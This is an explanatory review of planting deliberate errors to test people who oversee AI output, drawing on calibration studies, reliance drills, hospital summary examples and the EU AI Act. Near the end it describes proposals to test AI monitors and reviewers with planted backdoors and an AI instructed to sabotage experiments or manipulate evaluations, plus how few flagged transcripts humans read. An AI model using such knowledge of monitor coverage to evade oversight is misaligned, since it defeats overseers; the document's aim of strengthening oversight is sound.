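People may also change how they use an AI without becoming better judges of themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 online participants practise fraction arithmetic and then take a six-question test without help. One group practised without AI, and four groups had an AI assistant that gave the full answer only if asked. Of those four groups, one received metacognitive feedback, one earned fewer points for a correct answer after asking for more help, one had both, and one had neither.

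After each practice problem, people received feedback on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to notice next time. For example, they might be told that they had read a solution rather than worked one out.

Feedback roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for the full answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00). In the groups without the points scheme, people asked for it on 13% of problems with feedback and 18% without. Feedback also improved test scores. Both results were significant in the one-sided tests that Maier and colleagues had planned, but their confidence intervals either just reach or slightly include no effect.

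The researchers also asked people to predict their test score and rate their confidence in each answer. On average, every group scored 0.5 to 0.9 questions higher than it had predicted. The five groups did not differ significantly in this prediction error (p = 0.219) or in metacognitive sensitivity (p = 0.662), for which average AUCs were between 0.70 and 0.76.

The sensitivity result does not rule out a useful effect. An AUC requires at least one right and one wrong answer, so the researchers could calculate it for only 401 people, and six answers per person give only a crude estimate. The data are compatible with feedback alone raising the AUC by about 0.14, or lowering it slightly, compared with having neither feedback nor the points scheme.

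The feedback also did not indicate whether an answer was right, and every group saw the correct solution after each practice problem. The trial therefore tested whether people know themselves better after reflecting on their use of AI, not whether learning about their mistakes has that effect. Participants were practicing problems rather than overseeing the assistant, so relying on it less did not mean catching more of its errors.

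These participants underestimated themselves. Koch, however, describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solving logic problems with an AI overestimated their scores by about four points. Simply lowering confidence would have reduced that overestimation but made the first group's underestimation worse.

### An interface that made people surer of their mistakes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on supervising AI agents. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on an agent that browses the web and records its steps.

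In the first study, people used the agent's existing display. One task was to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent had guessed a child's ticket price it could not find, and only three of the people noticed. In the second study, people tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

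The third study tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Each person judged four answers with the new interface and four with the old one, and half of the answers were wrong. When people identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose only from 35 to 37 of 48 judgements (72.9% to 77.1%).

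The reported averages are enough to calculate how many judgements fell into each category and how confident people were in them, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence in right judgements | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Average confidence in mistaken judgements | 3.3 | 4.8 |

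People caught no more errors with the new interface than with the old one, and their accuracy improved only because they raised two fewer false alarms. With the old interface, people were less confident when they were mistaken, so a supervisor could have used low confidence to choose which judgements to recheck. That difference disappeared with the new interface, and people's average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.64 to 4.82.

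One likely reason is the green ticks beside requirements the agent reported completing. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand to follow the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if that report was wrong. Koch describes a related result from Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer AI explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

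The study had 12 people and 11 accepted errors under each interface, so the size of the confidence effect is very uncertain, and its confidence interval almost reaches zero. The study is still a good reason not to evaluate an oversight tool by asking supervisors how confident they feel.

### What a planted error teaches about oneself

Planted errors should improve calibration because they reveal misses that would otherwise stay hidden. Suppose the hospital reviewer expects to catch 90% of errors but catches only 12 of 20 planted ones. Being told of each miss immediately would make it hard for the reviewer to keep believing the 90% estimate. Catching 12 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%, which is a wide range but enough to show that 90% was too high.

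The same mechanism can mislead if the planted errors are too easy. A reviewer who catches 19 of 20 obvious planted errors but only half of the natural ones would have good reason to overestimate how many natural errors they catch. Airport screeners who judge their ability by their projection scores could make a similar mistake, since the screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues caught a smaller share of items in covert tests than of projected items.

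Laboratory experiments support this worry. In *Manipulating Prior Beliefs Causally Induces Under- and Overconfidence*, Van Marcke and colleagues (2024) changed people's beliefs about their ability during training on a perceptual task. One experiment used misleading feedback about how they compared with others, and the other varied the difficulty of the training. Both methods changed people's confidence in the later test but not their accuracy.

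Such a shift may also spread beyond the errors that caused it. In *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence*, people received manipulated feedback on one of two tasks, which involved letters or coloured dots. The feedback also changed their confidence on the other task, though the evidence for this was modest (p = 0.036). In Becker's letter searches, by contrast, planted targets of one kind did not help people find another kind. A reviewer who catches many planted dosage errors could therefore become more confident about finding omissions without getting better at finding them.

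### Whether feedback on mistakes corrects confidence

Several experiments have tested this kind of feedback in medical diagnosis, without automation. In *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) asked 69 trainee general practitioners to diagnose 12 written cases and rate their confidence. Half saw the correct diagnosis after each case. The cases were hard, and each group got about 42% right.

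Feedback did not significantly reduce the gap between confidence and accuracy, and it made doctors less confident when they were right. On a nine-point scale, average confidence in correct diagnoses was 5.9 with feedback and 6.5 without it, while average confidence in wrong diagnoses was 5.1 with feedback and 5.3 without it. Doctors who learned of their mistakes seem to have become more cautious in general, which does not help them decide which diagnoses to recheck.

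An earlier experiment by Nederhand and colleagues found that similar feedback improved calibration on easy cases. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that participants may have repeated the same high rating. On easy cases that rating would usually be accurate, as "99% sure" usually is for a reviewer who approves almost everything from a reliable AI.

Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, obtained better results with chest X-rays. Interns diagnosed 20 images and received either no feedback, only whether each diagnosis was right, or that plus the correct diagnosis and an explanation. They then diagnosed ten new images without feedback. The table shows the results for the 116 interns who finished, with confidence converted to a percentage.

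| | No feedback | Right or wrong only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new images | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 8 points | −1 point | −4 points |

Feedback closed the gap between confidence and accuracy mainly by making the interns more accurate, though their confidence also rose slightly less than their accuracy did. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the interns became better at judging their own accuracy. Feedback did not improve calibration on difficult images, but the test included only two.

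Two much larger experiments on simple visual judgements help explain these mixed results. In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, Haddara and Rahnev (2022) tested 518 people in total and gave about half of them feedback after every trial. Feedback reduced bias but improved neither their ability to make the judgements nor their metacognitive sensitivity. If planted errors work the same way, messages about them may correct a reviewer's overall confidence without showing them which approvals to doubt.

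### Training confidence directly

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma et al., 2024) compared three ways to bring people's confidence in line with their accuracy when they make decisions with an AI. The methods were asking people to consider why their answer might be wrong, asking them to treat their confidence as a bet, and showing them how well their past confidence had matched their accuracy.

Considering the opposite, betting, and seeing past calibration all improved people's performance on the task. Considering the opposite and seeing past calibration also made confidence more appropriate overall, whereas betting at most reduced overconfidence. Considering the opposite made the experience less pleasant, so Ma and colleagues chose calibration feedback for their next study. This feedback took extra time and required items with known answers. A hospital that plants errors already has such items,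 so it could show reviewers how confident they had been about the planted errors they approved.

Studies of such training need a control group, because practice alone can bring confidence closer to accuracy. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 164 people judged their own ability, underestimating it by an average of 14.5 points before a task and 6.3 points after it. The change differed between people with and without feedback (p = 0.039), but both groups' judgments became significantly more accurate.

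Letting people reassess an initial confidence rating may also help. Elosegi, Rahnev and Soto (2024), in *Think twice*, found that this improved metacognition in a visual task. But *Reporting confidence decreases response and change-of-mind accuracy in a perceptual decision task* found that people made less accurate judgements when they had to report their confidence. It is unknown whether either result applies to reading medical summaries.

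### When doubting oneself means trusting the machine

Correcting a reviewer's overconfidence could backfire if the reviewer responds by deferring to the AI. In Colombatto's first study, people with less confidence in themselves asked for advice more often and copied more of it. In Maier's trial, people who felt less confident about fractions asked for more full answers. Both findings are correlations, so they do not show that lowering someone's confidence makes them rely more on AI. But a reviewer who has just missed several planted errors might reasonably conclude that the AI is the better judge.

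The result may depend on how the hospital tells the reviewer about the miss. "You missed an error" is only about the reviewer, while "The summary gave the wrong dose, and the record shows the right one" also gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the AI and a way to check it next time.

Planted errors can also make reviewers underestimate the AI's accuracy. If the hospital plants errors in 5% of summaries and the AI makes errors in 2% of the rest, about 7% of all summaries will contain errors. Reviewers who cannot tell which errors were planted will think the AI makes errors more than three times as often as it does. This false belief may partly explain why planting improves detection, since people flag more when errors seem common. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted would correct the belief, but might also make them less vigilant.

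No published experiment appears to have measured all three kinds of confidence before and after supervisors of an automated system encountered planted errors. A hospital could collect much of this evidence itself by periodically asking reviewers what share of errors they expect to catch and how often they think the AI is wrong, and by having them rate their confidence in a sample of approvals. It could then use the planted errors they approved to check whether the approvals they were least confident in were the most likely to be wrong.

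## The costs of planting errors in live oversight, and how to run it

When an employer plants errors in live work, a reviewer who approves them would normally send them into use. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for planting errors in AI advice, called a reliance drill, which makes the AI's output worse on purpose and tests whether the user accepts it anyway. The paper defines people as over-reliant if they follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. By that definition, a reviewer who misses an error they could not have found is not over-reliant, so a fair drill needs errors the reviewer is able to find.

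### A drill in five steps

Hunter and colleagues' main example is an AI that drafts doctors' replies to patients' emails. Investigators first choose the error to plant, which must matter but not be obvious. If a careful person would get everything right and a small error would spoil the result, any small error will do. If speed also matters, managers have to decide how bad a quick AI answer must be before a slower human one is better. If nobody can set that threshold in advance, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting errors of varying severity and seeing which ones people miss.

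Investigators can plant an error by editing the output by hand or by prompting the model to make the mistake. Hunter and colleagues got GPT-4o Mini to name the wrong heart condition by telling it to mislead the user with a very short, convincing explanation. Prompting the model saves labour, but it is risky in live work because the model may add a second error that nobody has recorded. Unusually short answers could also reveal that the error is a test. Someone would have to check each planted output before a doctor saw it.

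The next step is to assess the risk, which depends on how reliably investigators can stop a drill before it does harm. They should be less confident of this where people work under time pressure, make open-ended or irreversible decisions, or have few fail-safes. Email drills are fairly safe because most emails are not urgent and the software can block sending during a drill. Doctors could also suspend drills when a patient needs a quick reply. Hunter and colleagues consider live drills always too dangerous in nuclear command and control. They recommend that military staff who watch for hostile activity do drills in a training environment, and that these drills be long to imitate the sustained attention the job requires.

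In the drill, the AI would add a small medical inaccuracy to about one email in 1,000, and the system would flag any doctor who tried to send it. A doctor who sends 50 emails a day would see about one planted error every 20 working days. That is probably too rare to change anyone's sense of how common errors are, but the drill could still remind doctors that errors happen and measure how often a large group of doctors misses them.

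Afterwards, investigators check whether the doctor rejected the faulty advice and, if not, repair any harm. They also look for harm that develops more slowly, such as anxiety or a new distrust of good advice, and hold a debriefing. Finally, they correct over-reliance, starting with a simple warning. People who keep failing might take a course on checklists and guided reflection. If many people fail, the organisation may need to add fail-safes or, in extreme cases, remove the AI.

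All of this is a proposal. Hunter and colleagues also outline a trial with about 150 medical students but report no results. One group would see one or two planted errors among 50 to 100 questions and receive feedback.

### When a planted error escapes

An airport screener who misses a projected gun lets nothing dangerous through, because the gun exists only on the screen, but a false sentence planted in a medical summary can reach a patient's record if the reviewer misses it. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much this difference matters.

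Suppose the hospital's AI has improved until only one summary in 1,000 contains a natural error, and a team of reviewers checks 1,000 summaries a day. The hospital plants errors in 20 summaries a day, and the detection rate rises from 60% to 75% for both kinds of error. Over 20 days, reviewers catch 15 of the 20 natural errors instead of 12. They also miss 100 of the 400 planted errors, and the hospital must withdraw each of these before anyone acts on it. If an escaped planted error does as much harm as a natural one, the benefit is canceled when three of those 100 withdrawals fail.

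The general formula follows from setting the benefit equal to the harm. Let p be the natural error rate, ρ the planting rate, h the new detection rate and Δh its rise. Planting prevents pΔh natural errors per output. Reviewers miss ρ(1 − h) planted errors per output, and a share f of these escape. The two are equal when

f = pΔh / (ρ(1 − h))

In the example, this is (0.001 × 0.15) / (0.02 × 0.25), or 3%. The table keeps the same rise in detection and varies the two error rates.

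| Natural errors per 1,000 | Planted errors per 1,000 | Extra natural errors caught in 20 days | Planted errors missed in 20 days | Break-even share of failed withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 25 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.3% |

The better the AI, the lower the break-even share of failed withdrawals. Planting fewer errors helps, but it probably also makes the rise in detection smaller, and the third row doesn't account for that. The assumed rise of 15 percentage points is also generous. If detection rises by only about six points, as in Becker's last letter-search experiment, the break-even share in the main example falls to about 1%.

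The hospital therefore needs to withdraw planted errors automatically. If the software holds every planted summary at approval and substitutes the correct version, failures should be far rarer than 1%. They may not be that rare if a clerk has to send a correction afterwards. Even if the software blocks every planted summary, a doctor who sees a false dose while approving one might repeat it to a nurse before the software replaces it. Live planting is safer with reviewers who only check summaries and have no part in treatment.

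Another option is to plant errors in old summaries whose patients no longer need them, although reviewers might recognise these by their dates or names. The hospital could also plant less harmful errors. If a planted error would do a tenth of the harm of a natural one, the break-even share rises tenfold, to 30%. But reviewers would then practise finding minor errors, and planting seems to help mostly with the kind of error planted.

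Counting both harms equally may also be too lenient on the hospital. A patient harmed by an error the hospital planted would have a stronger complaint than a patient harmed by a mistake it was trying to catch.

### Time, false alarms and distrust of good advice

Writing 400 planted errors at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours. Reviewers may also slow down, as Becker's students did. If each summary takes three minutes to check, checking 1,000 a day takes 50 hours, and a 5% slowdown adds two and a half hours a day. Over 20 days, the writing and the slower checking together take 117 hours, or 39 hours for each additional natural error caught. That much time may be justified to prevent a fatal dose but not a spelling mistake.

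Testing reviewers with planted errors takes much more of their time where checking is slow. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gives a hypothetical case in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, in which an AI agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person takes 11 hours to verify them. If the bank made up an entire loan file for a test, checking it would take more than a working day. The bank could instead plant an error in a real file, which someone would have to check anyway.

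Reviewers of AI-written code may have little attention to spare. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%, while human reviewers made fewer comments per thousand lines. Comment counts are only a rough measure of attention. But if reviewers are already skimming, planting errors without giving them more time may just mean that more planted errors are missed and have to be withdrawn.

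A looser criterion can add far more false alarms when errors are hard to recognise. Suppose it accounts for the whole rise from 60% to 75% in the example. With sensitivity d′ = 2, the false alarm rate would go from about 4% to 9%, and reviewers would wrongly flag about 1,000 more summaries over the 20 days to catch three more natural errors. With d′ = 4, they would wrongly flag about seven more summaries.

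Distrust of correct output is harder to see, because a reviewer may rewrite a good summary without flagging it. Hunter and colleagues want debriefings to explain that the AI can also notice things a doctor would overlook. Debriefings should also give numbers, because in the example the planted errors make the AI look 21 times worse than it is. The hospital can track how many correct summaries reviewers reject or rewrite, and plant fewer errors if that number rises.

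### Consent, anxiety and blame

Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious if someone could trick them at any moment, and advise employers to monitor mental health and morale. They cite no measurements of how often drills make staff anxious. The risk probably depends a good deal on what happens to people who fail.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planted errors, which it calls canaries, as one of several ways to monitor overseers. It suggests that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, move to other work or be retrained. It also acknowledges that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. That could also make the data less informative, an example of Goodhart's law, because reviewers whose jobs depend on catching planted errors have a strong motive to learn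 what those errors look like.

Reporting results for the team as a whole can lower the stakes. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, advises companies to inject errors periodically and share the results anonymously with everyone. Each reviewer could still get private feedback on their own misses. Coney reports no results from organisations that have tried this.

Reviewers can consent to a programme without being warned of each error. The hospital can tell them that it plants errors, roughly how often, who sees the scores and what happens after a miss, but keep the timing secret. Radiologists consented to having researchers plant test cases among their normal work, and airport screeners know that some of the threats they see are projected. In the EU, scores attached to a named reviewer are personal data, so data protection law limits what the hospital may do with them.

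A reviewer's agreement to planted errors does not cover patients. An error planted in a current patient's summary exposes that patient to a small risk for the benefit of others, which is another reason to use old or invented records. American clinical laboratories already do something similar. Regulators require them to process test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real ones, and no patient is waiting for those results.

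Scores can also shift blame from the organisation to its reviewers. Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that evaluates AI agents, and argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that overseers need time, training and authority. People without these can become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. If a reviewer has 30 seconds for a summary that takes three minutes to check, a low detection rate reflects the schedule more than the reviewer. Hunter and colleagues allow for this by treating widespread failure as a fault in the organisation, but their drill begins by flagging individuals. The hospital should record how much time reviewers had and look at the team's workload before it sends anyone on a course.

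### Secret programmes, announced programmes and test sessions

An entirely secret programme would show how people behave when they suspect nothing, but the first feedback on a planted error would reveal it. Without feedback, reviewers would not know what they had missed, and they might feel betrayed when they discovered the programme.

| Design | What reviewers know | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
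| Secret live programme | Nothing | Measuring ordinary behaviour | Deceives staff and cannot give feedback |
| Announced live programme, secret timing | That the hospital plants errors, and about how often | Keeping people alert and measuring detection | Reviewers may look for signs of planting |
| Announced live drill | When the drill will happen | Testing with extra safeguards in place | People may be careful only during the drill |
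| Separate test session | That they are being tested | Testing dangerous errors safely | Does little to keep people alert in later work |

Hunter and colleagues prefer unpredictable, unannounced drills for realism, and separate environments for safety. As a compromise, they suggest that a manager could secretly choose when to run each drill, so that none coincides with an emergency. This fits an announced programme well, because reviewers can agree to the rules without knowing when the next error will come.

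People tend to perform better in separate test sessions than in their normal work. The radiologists, for example, missed more planted cancers in their normal work than in a test session, though prevalence probably explains part of that difference. A test session can still expose serious weaknesses. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that passed the automatic checks, and sometimes visibly failed them.

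People readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. A planted error that triggers an automatic warning would therefore be a poor test of whether people can find errors without help.

In live work, reviewers might spot planted errors by noticing a change in writing style, comparing notes with colleagues, or asking the AI to produce the summary again to see whether the suspicious sentence disappears. Hunter and colleagues add that some reviewers may turn to AI systems outside the employer's control to get around the drills. Pasting patient records into such a system would create a privacy problem worse than many of the errors.

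Reusing errors that the AI once made would remove most differences in style between planted and natural errors. The hospital can also have a second person audit a random sample of approved summaries. If reviewers catch 95% of planted errors but the audit keeps finding natural ones, the planted errors are too easy or too recognisable. The audit must be large when natural errors are very rare. If one summary in 1,000 contains an error and reviewers catch 75% of these errors, an auditor would have to read about 4,000 approved summaries to find one that they missed.

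A hospital could proceed cautiously by first testing the errors on volunteers in a separate session, then running the automatic withdrawal on summaries that nobody will use, and only then planting errors in live work. It should decide beforehand how many failed withdrawals would stop the programme. In the example, two escaped errors in 20 days would cancel most of the benefit.

### How much a score can show

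Suppose a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted errors. The detection rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%, which is too wide to justify a decision about that person. If the whole team catches 300 of 400, the interval is about 71% to 79%, which is narrow enough to compare one month with another as long as the planted errors are equally difficult in both.

A single miss is even weaker evidence of over-reliance. At the rate Hunter and colleagues suggest for emails, a doctor would see about 12 planted errors a year. A doctor who catches 95% of errors would still have a 46% chance of missing at least one of them. It is sensible to tell the doctor about a miss immediately, but not to record them as over-reliant because of it.

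Employers will also find it difficult to show that planting helps reviewers catch natural errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share caught from 60% to 75%, the hospital would need about 150 natural errors with planting and 150 without it. At one a day, that would take about ten months, and auditors would have to find every error that reviewers missed. Most employers will have to infer the benefit from planted errors, which is reasonable only if these are about as hard to find as natural ones.

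However many errors are planted, they don't show how well people find other kinds of error. For example, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information, so the combined systems would have had a perfect score if he had planted only false statements.

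Litvak does not know how closely his mixture of errors matches that in real papers, and he did not measure false alarms. Tests of people have the same two limits. The hospital should report separate scores for wrong doses, missing allergies and each other kind of error, along with the share of correct summaries that reviewers reject. With only 20 planted errors across four kinds, each score would be based on five errors, so these scores too make sense only for the team as a whole.

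### Tests for people who oversee AI agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI consists of controlled studies with artificial tasks or conceptual arguments, and that research on how people oversee AI at work is only beginning. Proposals to test overseers in live work have come before the evidence needed to assess them.

The most specific proposal comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) want governments to know how well the leading AI companies supervise the agents that do their research. They propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' work and reporting the share that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss. They also suggest giving senior staff flawed proposals on decisions reserved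 for people, such as whether to deploy a model, and counting how many they reject.

Apollo has tested some of the companies' AI monitors in this way. Pistillo and colleagues write that nobody has run, or at least publicly shared, a comparable test of the human reviewers behind these monitors. According to their report, Anthropic has not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. They caution that people who suspect a test behave differently, so test scores would probably overstate how well reviewers detect problems in ordinary work.

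Planting flaws to test the whole system would reveal little about the people in it. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them after automated filtering. If planted flaws had the same chance as other flagged transcripts, only one in 2,000 would reach a person, so putting 20 in front of reviewers would take 40,000 flagged flaws. To test the reviewers, the company would have to add flaws directly to their queue. Adding 20 in one week would make flaws 29% of what reviewers read and might change how they read. Adding one a week would be less noticeable, but reaching 20 would take 20 weeks.

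*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes testing oversight in a separate environment that copies the company's normal research process. An AI system there would follow instructions to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate evaluations, and the company would report how many attempts its oversight caught in each kind of task. This avoids the danger of a real backdoor escaping. However, the paper rates the proposal's feasibility as only low to moderate and acknowledges that a controlled test does not measure the oversight a company achieves in practice.

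Requests for approval may be the easiest place to plant errors live. Many agents ask a person before they delete files or spend money. The software could insert a request that the person should refuse, and not carry it out even if the person approves it. A missed error would do no direct harm, as long as the software reliably separates planted requests from real ones. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to such requests, so a test is plausibly needed. They also suggest measures that require no deception, such as checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often. Faster approval could also mean that the reviewer has become more skilled, and a few planted errors would help distinguish skill from inattention.

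Neither Mitchell and colleagues nor Hunter and colleagues report results from an organisation that has planted errors among an AI's live outputs to test staff. Published results from live work come mainly from related fields such as airport screening, radiology and phishing.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Hunter and colleagues suggest that the law might oblige organisations to test for over-reliance, and point to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, but its requirements are weaker. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must also supply them in a way that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. The article does not mention planted errors or require anyone to measure how many errors overseers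 catch.

Awareness is a modest standard, since warnings about AI errors have worked inconsistently in experiments. It is also hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts too much responsibility on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The provider of the hospital's AI can write a warning, but the hospital decides how many summaries a reviewer must check in an hour. But Article 14 lets providers identify oversight measures for their customers to carry out, so a provider could recommend a programme of planted errors.

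These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the hospital's summariser counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated medical device, the 2028 date would apply.

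Providers also lack detailed guidance on what will count as compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems has appeared, and it concerns quality management. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls for methods to evaluate whether oversight works, but warns that the legal criteria are difficult to turn into tests. A team's detection rate on realistic planted errors would be better evidence than a signed statement that its members had read about automation bias. A regulator would still need to know which errors the hospital had planted and how many correct summaries the team had rejected.
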